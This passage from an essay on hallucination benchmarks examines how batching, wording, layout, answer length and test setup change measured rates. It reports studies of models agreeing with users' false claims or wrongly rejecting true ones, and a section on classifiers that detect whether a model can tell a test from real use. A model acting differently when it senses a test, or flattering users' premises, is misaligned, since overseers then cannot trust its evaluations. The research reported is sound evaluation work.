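| One question with a real answer | Some increase in abstention on the easier questions |
| One of each | Almost the same as with the answered example alone |

The "No Answer" example supports half of the hypothesis, since one abstention in the context made others more likely. The answered example counts against the other half, that each answer encourages another, because it increased abstention on the easier questions.

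One answered example may not be enough to set a pattern, and nine in a row could have a different effect. The researchers also supplied the examples instead of using the model's own earlier replies, and every prompt explicitly allowed the model to abstain. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a list of answers always makes a model more likely to invent answers.

If declining or answering one question makes a model more likely to do the same on the next, a list could also make errors cluster in certain runs without changing the average. A model asked for ten birthdays might decline all ten in one run and invent all ten in another, depending on how it handled the first.

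The same study shows how strongly training affects how often a model declines to answer. Zhou, Jin and colleagues trained the small model with rewards for correct answers and for correct abstentions. In the original training set, 12.4% of questions were unanswerable, and the trained model declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions in the test. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the model declined every test question, including 2,544 that had answers, which eliminated invented answers but made the model useless.

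Training on the original mix had the opposite effect on a different reading test. Before training, the model declined 1,266 of the test's 1,531 unanswerable questions, and afterwards it declined only 11. Since two versions of one small model can differ this much, a format effect found in one model may well be absent in another.

### No inventions in 5,760 trials

VeyraBench, Eliav's benchmark built around a fictional world, is the clearest case of a single-question test in which models invented no answers. Its absent-fact questions are about named star systems, guilds and creatures. At each text length, Eliav asked 20 of these questions three times in each of four text formats, for 240 trials per model. Eliav tested two models at six lengths and three models at four, for a total of 5,760 trials.

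The counts in Eliav imply that each call to a model contained only one question, though the paper doesn't state this. For a model tested at all six lengths, the three types of question add up to 3 × 240 × 6 = 4,320 trials. Twenty fixed questions, repeated at the five larger lengths, add 1,200. The total is 5,520, exactly the number of calls Eliav reports for each of these models. However, the same arithmetic gives 21,840 responses for all five models, while the paper reports 30,480.

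The high refusal rates come from a different type of question, one with a false premise. For example, Eliav told a model that a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide and asked whether that was right, when the text gave 412 thousand. Only two of the five models reached refusal rates of 79% to 90%:

| Model | Refusals with the shortest text | Refusals with the longest text tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 90% |
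| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 79% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 15% |

These refusals matter for interpreting the zero, because a model that refuses every question can't invent an answer. Eliav points out that the absent-fact questions alone can't distinguish a model that has checked the text from one that declines by reflex. But with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, every model correctly answered at least 98% of the questions whose answers were in the text, so none was refusing indiscriminately. Those lengths account for 3,600 of the 5,760 absent-fact trials. The zero is less impressive for the longest texts, because in one format most of Claude Sonnet 5's failures to recall facts from the longest text were refusals rather than wrong answers.

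VeyraBench never put several questions in one prompt, so it can't show that the models invented nothing because they were asked one question at a time. Its questions are also about a text the model can search, whereas a birthday question depends on memory. The same models might abstain reliably when a fact is missing from the text but still guess when it is missing from their training data.

### When a mixed list might help

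A list could also make a model more careful than separate questions would. If the list contains Albert Einstein, Charles Darwin and eight obscure bishops, the contrast might make it clearer that the model can recall some dates and not others. Or the model might decline to give a date for one bishop, and that reply could then serve as an example for the rest, like the "No Answer" example in the study by Zhou, Jin and colleagues.

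To decide between the two possibilities, a tester would ask a model the same unanswerable questions alone, in lists where every question is unanswerable, and in lists where half are answerable. The instructions and the permission to abstain would stay the same, and each question would appear equally often in every position. Kreutner and colleagues' software could present the questions, and Eliav's fictional world could supply them, since it states some facts and omits others about the same kinds of thing.

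| Explanation | Inventions in an all-unanswerable list, compared with single questions | Inventions in a mixed list, compared with single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks encourage answers | More | More |
| Contrast encourages abstention | About the same | Fewer |

Two additions to the test would show what caused any difference between batched and single questions. The tester could compare the first answer in each batch with the answer to the same question asked alone. More invented answers in the batch would point to the blanks or the other questions rather than to earlier answers. The tester could also ask a single question with the same numbered blank it has in the list. If the model then invented more answers, the cause would be the blank rather than the number of questions.

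The tester would also have to count how often the model declines the answerable questions. Fewer invented answers in the mixed list would be an improvement only if the model still gave Einstein's and Darwin's birthdays. If it declined those more often too, the list would have made it more cautious but no better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

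## Wording and answer options

The wording and answer options of a question can change the measured hallucination rate, even when each run contains only one question. "What is the bishop's birthday?", "Is the bishop's birthday 3 March?" and a choice between four dates all test the same fact, but they differ in how often a guess is correct and in whether the format allows "I don't know" as an answer. When testers compare single questions with a list, they may also change the wording, the answer options or the expected length of the answer, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the number of questions.

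### What a blind guess earns

Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers in a test and picks at random from $m$ possible answers whenever it doesn't know. Its expected accuracy is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{m}$$

If a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score barely above 40% on open questions about birthdays, which have 365 possible answers. It will score 55% on questions with four options and 70% on yes/no questions. A tester who counts every wrong answer as a hallucination will therefore report a rate of about 60%, 45% or 30%, even though the model knows the same amount in each case.

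| Format | Chance that a blind guess is right | What usually counts as a hallucination | Can the model abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Very low (1 in 365 for a birthday) | A false statement in the model's own words | Yes, unless the instructions forbid it |
| Four options | 25% | Choosing a wrong option | Only if an option or the instructions allow it |
| Yes/no | 50% | Accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one | Only if a third answer is available |

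Open questions are the closest to ordinary use, but their answers are the hardest to grade. *DefAn* (2024) makes grading easier by using over 75,000 prompts whose answers are all names, places, dates or numbers. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus asked 29 models about his own life so that he could recognise every error himself. He also tested language models as graders, and the best ones scored 0.93 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

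Some multiple-choice tests use the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options instead of having it write an answer. For example, the MC1 scoring method for TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions, adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. This method always selects an option, so the model can't abstain. A wrong choice also doesn't show that the model would have made the same claim if asked an open question.

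*HalluLens* (2025) argues that TruthfulQA measures factuality rather than hallucination, partly because some of its reference answers are debatable. When asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama 3.1 models said that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". This counted as an error because the reference answer is that "WIKI" doesn't stand for anything.

A model that knows nothing can still get about half of yes/no questions right by guessing. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on artificial worlds whose true state a program can check, and counted every answer that contradicted that state as a hallucination. GPT-4o had an error rate of 51% on yes/no questions about a chessboard in its prompt, such as whether one piece could capture another, and 92% when it had to count the pieces captured over a long series of moves. Guessing would produce an error rate of about 50%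 on the yes/no questions, so the lower rate is no evidence that GPT-4o understood the board any better than it followed the captures.

Guessing can score even higher when one answer is correct more often than the others. *HaluEval* (2023) includes 5,000 ChatGPT responses, and human annotators found hallucinations in 977 of them. A model asked whether each response contains a hallucination would be right 80% of the time if it always answered no. Such a test also measures whether a model recognises a false claim rather than whether it would make one, and Zhang and colleagues' work on snowballing showed that the same model can make a false claim and recognise it as false.

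### Stable averages and unstable answers

Small changes to a prompt can alter many individual answers without changing the average score. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this *prompt multiplicity* in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 open models, from GPT-J to Llama 3, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and asked each question with several prompts that should have been equivalent. They shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and the worked examples before the question on TruthfulQA.

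They used two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two prompts lead to different answers. *Self-consistency* applies to a single question and is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. If $f_a$ is the share of prompts that lead to answer $a$, then

$$\text{self-consistency}=\sum_a f_a^2$$

If nine of ten prompts give one answer and the tenth gives another, self-consistency is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the split is eight to two, self-consistency is 0.68. Ganesh and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, so they would call the first question *prompt-agnostic* and the second *prompt-sensitive*.

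On Med-HALT, accuracy hardly moved between prompts, but most of the larger models changed their answers to at least half of the questions:

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between prompts | Questions with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29.0% | 0.4 points | 52% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 28.5% | 0.6 points | 56% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 61% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31% |

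Guessing can keep a model's average score stable even when many of its answers change. A model that guessed at random on 1,000 four-option questions would almost always score between 22% and 28%. If it guessed again, about 750 of its answers would change, but its score would be similar because the gains and losses would mostly cancel out.

The two Llama models in the table have almost the same accuracy but make different kinds of errors. In one example, the model has to choose a treatment for a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, which is wrong because the drug has known risks in pregnancy. A test with only one prompt would miss this difference.

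Some correct answers were also unstable. Ganesh and colleagues report accuracies of 25% to 30% on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but found that models were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of the questions. Errors on TruthfulQA mostly stayed the same from prompt to prompt, as one would expect from a test of popular myths, while errors on Med-HALT changed much more often.

Like a failure rate per run, ambiguity can only rise as the tester adds prompts, because one unusual answer is enough to count a question as ambiguous. Self-consistency doesn't have this problem. The results are also limited to multiple choice and to models that are now old. An open test would require deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and Ganesh and colleagues avoided this because an automatic judge would add its own errors.

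The evidence from open questions is mixed. *DefAn* reports that most of the models it tested, which included GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered paraphrased questions consistently except when the answer was a number. But *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that three small models sometimes got a trivia question wrong under one wording after consistently answering it correctly under another. Some of these errors came with high certainty, so a filter that removes only uncertain answers would miss them. *HACK* counts every answer that differs from the dataset's as a hallucination, so its counts could include refusals and valid alternatives.

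Putting a question in a list also changes its prompt, so some answers will probably change even if the other questions have no influence of their own. A tester can measure how often wording alone changes answers by asking each question by itself in two equivalent wordings. If 30% of answers change between the two wordings and 32% change between the single question and the list, the changed answers are weak evidence that the list matters. To show that the list format increases hallucination, the tester would need to find more answers changing from abstention to invention than from invention to abstention.

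### How a blank space can change an abstention rate

Rather than wait for a model to abstain, some testers use a separate method to judge whether it knows the answer, and count a verdict that it doesn't as an abstention. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, checked whether six such methods gave the same verdicts after trivial changes to the prompt.

One of the methods, AskCal, prompts the model to answer and then state the probability that its answer is right; if that probability is below a cut-off, the answer counts as an abstention. Another, Embedding, uses a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The table shows the resulting abstention rates for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

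| Prompt | AskCal | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| Extra blank space, three tries | 7.7%, 7.7%, 31.8% | 66.3%, 23.4%, 9.1% |
| Shuffled options, three tries | 6.9%, 7.0%, 6.9% | 22.6%, 19.6%, 30.0% |
| One easy solved example, four tries | 8.1%, 73.2%, 61.4%, 7.6% | 38.1%, 53.6%, 56.7%, 74.9% |

The solved examples were questions such as "What is 2+2?", which can't have taught the model anything about the test. AskCal's abstention rate ranged from 8% to 73% depending on the example.

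The model's answers changed much less than these figures suggest. Among the questions that AskCal accepted both with and without the extra space, the model gave the same answer 93% of the time. The jumps more likely come from the cut-off, which the method sets by comparing stated confidence with accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Zhao and colleagues found that this procedure sometimes chose cut-offs as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. A slight shift in the model's stated confidence could therefore move the cut-off and reverse hundreds of verdicts. In another experiment, they replaced unreasonable cut-offs with 0.5, and the verdicts became more consistent, though still far from identical.

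Other methods had more stable abstention rates, but their decisions on individual questions were no more stable. One adds "None of the above" to the options and treats that choice as a sign that the model doesn't know. Its abstention rate stayed at about 7% when Zhao and colleagues added a blank space. But of the questions on which the model chose "None of the above" either with or without the space, it did so in both cases only 23% of the time.

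All of these questions were multiple choice, and none of the rates measure how often a model answers "I don't know" unprompted. The results are a reason to be cautious about studies that infer abstention from a confidence score. If such a study found that a list lowered abstention from 32% to 8%, the change would be no larger than the one a blank space caused here.

### The same scene in two layouts

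How a prompt arranges information can also affect errors. In another part of HalluWorld, Liu and colleagues placed objects in simple rooms made of square tiles and asked 839 questions about them. They described the rooms either as a list of objects or as a map drawn with text characters.

All 15 models and settings had a higher error rate with the map than with the list. GPT-5.5's rate was 1.1% with the list and 3.1% with the map, and GPT-4o-mini's was 18.8% and 39.5%. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of layout, because some rooms appeared in only one layout. The benchmark also has a third layout, which combines the list and the map with earlier observations. GPT-5.5's error rate with that layout was 21.3%, but it contains all the rooms with questions about cause and effect, the hardest kind for most models.

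The effect of the map depended on the question. Strong models could nearly always tell whether an object was present in either layout. When counting from the map, o3-mini was almost perfect, while GPT models without extended reasoning were right only 13% to 25% of the time. On questions that required converting directions from one point of view to another, every model's accuracy with the map fell to nearly zero.

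The list was not always the best choice either. Liu and colleagues also questioned models during a conversation in which the models were moving through the rooms. In four of five worlds, the models did better on questions about uncertainty with the map than with the combined layout.

A test of ten birthdays can have the same problem if the tester writes the single questions as sentences but puts the list in a table. The tester could keep the layout constant by putting each single question in its own one-row table.

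### Questions that contain a claim

A prompt may also contain a statement about the answer. Some HalluWorld rooms had a notice board that correctly explained how a gate worked. With the board, errors fell for eight of the 15 models and settings, rose for five and did not change for two. Liu and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors with the board than without it (42.0% compared with 28.4%), and suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning.

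False statements harmed the best models more consistently. When Liu and colleagues added a line of chess notation with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% (from about 1 to 14 of roughly 350 questions), even though the prompt still contained the correct board.

Users often include a claim in their question. "Who took the test?" measures whether a model can recall a fact. If Jerry took the test and George didn't, "Jerry took the test, didn't he?" measures whether the model will contradict a user who is right, and "George took the test, didn't he?" measures whether it will agree with a user who is wrong. A model that always agreed would be right whenever the user's claim was true and wrong whenever it was false, even if it knew none of the facts.

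The user's tone may also matter. *Phare* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, presents claims with different degrees of confidence, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". The Decoder reports that many of the models hallucinated more when the user sounded overly confident.

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a small one-person study from July 2026, shows how much results can differ when the premise changes. The author published a plan before collecting data and later released all the transcripts. Most of the striking results concern one episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which Jerry denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place* and takes a lie-detector test. Models often say that George, the character best known for lying, took the test.

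The author asked Claude models about the episode in two ways, without web search. One was a neatly worded question about which character takes the test. The other, originally typed carelessly on a phone, included the correct premise that Jerry didn't want people to know he liked the show.

| Model | Wrong answers to the tidy lookup | Wrongful corrections after the careless message |
|---|---|---|
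| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 almost always named Jerry in the lookup. But when the user correctly named Jerry in the careless message, 63% of its replies said it was George. Sonnet 4.6 failed every lookup, naming George 20 times and Elaine 16 times, but never wrongly corrected the careless message.

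The first column counts failures to recall a fact and the second counts rejections of a true statement, so subtracting one from the other, or averaging them, would produce a meaningless number. Sonnet 4.6's zero in the second column can't mean that it knew the answer. It agreed with the user in 31 of 36 replies and declined to answer in the other five. Haiku 4.5's zero in the first column isn't evidence of knowledge either, because it declined all 36 lookups. Fable 5 is the only model in the table whose two zeros seem to reflect knowledge of the fact.

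The difference for Opus 4.8 also can't be attributed entirely to typing errors, because the message containing them also included a true premise and asked about Jerry's motive rather than who took the test. The author partly separated these factors by correcting the typing, with the instructions from Anthropic's claude.ai app added to both versions. With the typing corrected, Opus 4.8's wrongful corrections fell from 14 of 30 to 5 of 30, but Sonnet 5's rose from 0 of 36 to 8 of 36.

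The effect also varied by fact. When the author asked about five well-established facts in careless wording, Opus 4.8 didn't wrongly correct any of them. In a wider test of eight facts, it rejected a true premise in 6 of 40 replies and accepted a false one in 5 of 40. The older Opus 4.7 rejected a true premise once and accepted a false one six times. All of these failures came from three sitcom questions.

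For real people, the typical problem was unjustified doubt. A model stated the documented finding when asked neutrally about the sinking of the ship *Empress of Ireland*. But when the user stated the same finding, the model disputed it, called it alleged or asked for sources in all five attempts. A tester who counts only invented facts would miss this, since a request for a source isn't a false statement.

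The figures are rough. Opus 4.8's 63% comes from 30 replies to a single question, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 81%. The systematic data cover only Claude models. Only the first stage was preregistered, and the author calls everything after it exploratory. The author also added several results after publication, including Sonnet 4.6's 36 failed lookups.

The study's original automatic grader took the first character named in a reply as the model's answer. This created about ten false findings, because a reply may name the wrong character in order to reject it. In a question about the film *Django Unchained*, the grader marked five correct answers wrong because the film's title contains a character's name. The published grades are instead based on reading the replies, and a full re-reading lowered Opus 4.8's rate for the careless message from 70% to 63%. Claude models did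 most of that reading, with spot checks by the author, so the new grades may also contain errors.

The old rule could also miss real errors. It covered only Jerry and George, but Sonnet 5, which the author added after publication, tended to replace Jerry with Elaine or Kramer. Sonnet 5's wrongful corrections mentioned Jerry in order to reject him, so the automatic grader marked 12 of 13 as correct. The author found the mistake by reading the replies.

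### Requests for short answers

Asking for a brief answer may increase hallucination, although the best-known evidence dates from 2025. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) presented the first results from Phare, which covered leading models from eight AI laboratories. According to The Decoder, many of these models gave more false information when prompts included instructions such as "Answer briefly". One possible reason is that a model needs space to explain why a question's assumption is false, and with room for only one sentence it may answer the question as asked.

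It is less clear whether the newest models still have this weakness. Phare's second version, announced in *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)* (Combessie, 2025), added reasoning models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* sums up the hallucination results with the heading "Newer isn't always better", but this heading describes hallucination in general, not short answers specifically.

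*HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark, distinguishes answers that are entirely wrong from partial hallucinations, which mix correct and unsupported details. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, whose answers averaged 25 and 22 words, had more partial hallucinations than o3 and GPT-5, whose answers averaged 5 and 8 words. These models differ in many ways besides answer length, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the same model wrote less.

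The two findings are compatible. A short answer leaves less room to correct a false assumption or express doubt, while a long one contains more claims that could be wrong. Which effect is larger depends on the question and on whether the tester counts answers or claims. If the question asks for an obscure person's birthday, the main risk is a wrong date, and a longer answer mostly gives the model room to say that it isn't sure, or to add an invented birthplace.

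Testers who compare single questions with a list can easily overlook answer length. A model asked for one birthday may write a paragraph, but a model asked for ten will probably write one line for each. If it invents more dates in the list, the cause could be the shorter answers rather than the other nine questions. The tester can check by asking the single questions twice, once with no length limit and once with an instruction to reply in one line, and comparing the list with the one-line answers. All three versions should give the model the same permission to abstain.

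## Telling a format effect from a capability difference

If a tester asks model A one question per run and model B ten, the gap between their hallucination rates could come from the models, the number of questions per run, or both, so it can't show which model hallucinates more. It's easy to compare such rates by mistake when they come from different companies, or from tests of an old and a new model a year apart.

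Using the same format for both models avoids the mistake, but a shared format can still cost one model more than the other. The hallucination rates in this example are made up:

| Made-up example | One question per run | Ten questions per run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Model B | 6% | 7% | 1 point |

A invents less when the questions come singly, and B invents less when they come in a list. The list adds 8 points to A's rate and 1 point to B's, so the difference between the two differences is

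$$(12-4)-(7-6)=7\text{ points}$$

Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the format depends on the model. With no interaction, the gap between A and B would be the same in both formats, and a tester could compare the models in either. Here the interaction is large enough to reverse the ranking.

A reader who has only one figure for each model could therefore reach any of four conclusions:

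| Model A's format | Model B's format | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Single (4%) | Single (6%) | A is better by 2 points |
| Single (4%) | List (7%) | A is better by 3 points |
| List (12%) | Single (6%) | B is better by 6 points |
| List (12%) | List (7%) | B is better by 5 points |

The comparisons that use one format for both models are fair, but they give different results. The mismatched ones are hard to correct, because the list's effect on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. For example, the list added 8 points to A's hallucination rate, but subtracting 8 points from B's 7% rate on the list would give an estimate of −1% for B on single questions.

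A hallucination rate therefore depends on both the model and the format. Averaging across formats doesn't remove this dependence, because any average assumes a particular mix of uses. If a user sends a share $w$ of questions in lists of ten and the rest singly, the expected rates are $4+8w$ percent for A and $6+w$ percent for B. The rates are equal when $w = 2/7$, or about 29%, and A has the lower rate only when $w$ is smaller than that.

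The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a relative change. If a list raises one model's rate from 1% to 2% and another's from 10% to 15%, the second rate rises more in percentage points (5 against 1), but the first rises more in relative terms (100% against 50%). A reversed ranking appears on both scales, because it depends only on which rate is lower.

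### Formats that suit some models better than others

Published results often show interactions of this kind. GPT-4o named more objects correctly in some ROPE pictures when asked about five at once, while most other models named fewer. Pan and colleagues tested two small mathematics models, AReaL-boba-RL-7B and OpenThinker2-7B, whose ranking reversed when their problems came in batches. In the *Seinfeld* study, Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Sonnet 4.6 on the tidy question but far more likely to correct a user wrongly.

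The layout of a text can change the gap between two models several times over. Eliav gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same facts about the fictional world in four layouts, including Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists. With the longest text, about 512,000 tokens in its longest layout, the models recalled these shares of the facts:

| Layout | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gap |
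|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 100% | 66.7% | 33 points |
| Prose | 96.7% | 66.7% | 30 points |
| Table | 95.0% | 81.7% | 13 points |
| Plain lines | 93.3% | 86.7% | 7 points |

Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But testing only with Markdown would show a gap nearly five times as large as testing only with plain lines.

Most of the gap also comes from the model declining to answer, not from hallucination. Sonnet 5 failed on 20 of 60 attempts with the Markdown text, and in three in four of those failures it replied that it had insufficient information. It therefore gave a wrong answer on at most about five attempts, or 8%. A tester who scored every failure as a hallucination would report 33%.

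Moving instructions within the prompt had opposite effects on two models. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked for short essays that followed up to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. The rules were either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7, so Haiku's result rose by about 15 points relative to Gemini's. For Sonnet 5, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

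Sometimes a format effect comes from a malfunction. When Eliav wrote 40 rules as prose rather than plain lines, the share of rules Gemini 3.5 Flash followed dropped by 18 points, while the other four models' shares changed by less than one point. Many of Gemini's failed replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its internal check of the rules. Averaging the five models would have made this look like a small effect on all of them.

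### How far a test setup can move a score

ARC-AGI-3 shows a much larger setup effect, though it tests reasoning rather than hallucination. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it completes the levels compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

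ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from the organisation that runs the test, describes the two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, its hidden reasoning also stays available from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort:

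| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 points |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the standard score by as much as 45 points but the adapted score by only 3, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Extra computing doesn't explain the higher adapted scores, since the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens where the model solved the same game at the same effort level on both setups.

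The setup affected some models more than others. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on an adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one, a drop of 48 points. GPT-6.2 Astra dropped 30 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, well above Astra.

GPT-6.2 trails Fable 5.2 by 11 points when all the models share the standard setup, but it may lead by about 2 when each company's model has its own adapted setup. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, gives 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. The listed scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapted scores, so Fable's is probably an adapted score too.

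The same list gives the older GPT-5.6 a score of 7.78%, which comes from the standard setup and is easy to compare mistakenly with scores from other setups. Journalists had already made this mistake when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%, which came from a different setup, and many reports compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology news site TNW did too, then corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard setup, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from the change of setup.

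OpenAI had published evidence of this effect about five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

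Keeping more of the history helped in these games because each move depends on what the model has already worked out. The answers to ten questions about unrelated birthdays don't depend on each other, so the ARC-AGI-3 scores can't be used to predict whether a shared context would raise or lower a hallucination rate.

### Hallucination rates without a stated format

Readers often can't check whether two published hallucination rates were measured using the same question format. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, looked for the method in the system card, the document where a developer describes its tests of a model. They found "barely any details about the evaluation" and no mention of how many questions it used.

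Nothing in TNW's account suggests that OpenAI had changed the question format. OpenAI attributed variation of a few points in most tests to the version of the model, the software around it and chance differences between runs. But without knowing the number of questions, a reader can't judge whether chance is a plausible explanation. If each figure came from 100 independent questions, the difference of 2.2 points would be smaller than its standard error of 2.4. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

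Other tests can give very different rates for the same model. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience, which has its own questions and counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The difference doesn't make either 4.2% or 51% wrong, but comparing one company's 4.2% with another's 51% would be meaningless.

### Testing every model in both formats

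A tester has to vary two possible causes independently to separate their effects. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this principle to research on whether models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers had trained classifiers on models' internal activations to detect the distinction, but their test prompts usually looked like exam questions and their ordinary prompts looked like chat, so a classifier could separate the two by layout alone.

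Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests to Llama-3.1-8B as exam questions, and a classifier trained in the usual way labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It recognised none of the test prompts written as conversation. These errors show that a classifier can respond almost entirely to a prompt's format instead of the purpose a researcher wants it to detect. After training on all four combinations of purpose and format, the classifier mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test prompt. That perfect score may be inflated, because the conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, which the classifier could have learned to recognise.

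To tell a format effect from a capability difference, a tester can put the same questions to every model both singly and in lists. The tester can then calculate the difference in hallucination rate between models in each format, and between formats for each model. All the models should receive the same lists, with identical wording, answer options and permission to abstain.

Questions within each list should be in random order, and each question should appear in every position equally often. Rotating a fixed order, as in REST, balances the positions but keeps the same questions side by side. With lists of ten, the tester could instead run the whole question set ten times, each time drawing new groups and giving every question a position it hasn't had yet.

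Equal reasoning budgets are harder to arrange. A limit of 2,000 tokens per run gives a single question ten times as much room as a question in a list of ten. The tester can raise the list's limit to 20,000, but the model may still use most of that on the first few questions, so the tester should also record how many tokens it used. Effort level names aren't a reliable guide, since "high" can mean different things for different models. According to TNW, the score listed for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's launch page for another test, ExploitBench, at one point rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model.

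A tester can control for differences in question difficulty by repeating the same *anchor questions* in every condition. Eliav needed them because each text length had its own questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash's recall with the Markdown layout seemed to improve from 90% to 100% when the text doubled from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. On 20 anchor questions, its recall was close to perfect at both lengths, so the apparent improvement came from easier questions. In a comparison of formats, anchors would let the tester change the list length, or replace the other questions for newer models, and still compare the results with earlier ones. The tester would have to keep the anchors private, or later models might learn the answers in training.

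The questions should include answerable ones as well as absent-fact ones, and the tester should report correct, wrong and abstained answers separately. Suppose model A in the made-up example answers 100 answerable questions in each format. Its rise from 4 to 12 wrong answers could happen in two ways:

| Made-up results for model A | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 60 | 4 | 36 |
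| In a list, if it guesses more | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| In a list, if it loses answers it knew | 52 | 12 | 36 |

A clearer instruction to abstain might solve the problem if the list makes the model guess more. That instruction would do little if the list makes the model misstate facts it knows, and shorter lists might help more. The tester should also compare each question's result in the two formats, because changes that cancel out don't show up in the totals.

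### How many questions the comparison needs

Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a difference between two rates, because all four rates contribute error. For the made-up example, with $n$ independent questions for each rate, the standard error of the 7-point interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04(0.96)+0.12(0.88)+0.06(0.94)+0.07(0.93)}{n}}$$

With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a 7-point interaction would be clearly distinguishable from zero. But answers within a list are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.3 in lists of ten, the design effect raises the standard error to 3.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to more than 14. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size, the tester would need about 1,200 questions, compared with about 425 if the answers were independent.

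Asking the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the number. To take advantage of this, the tester can calculate the interaction for each question separately. Let $A_i^{\text{list}}$ be 1 if model A hallucinates on question $i$ in the list and 0 if it doesn't, and define the other three results in the same way:

$$d_i=(A_i^{\text{list}}-A_i^{\text{single}})-(B_i^{\text{list}}-B_i^{\text{single}})$$

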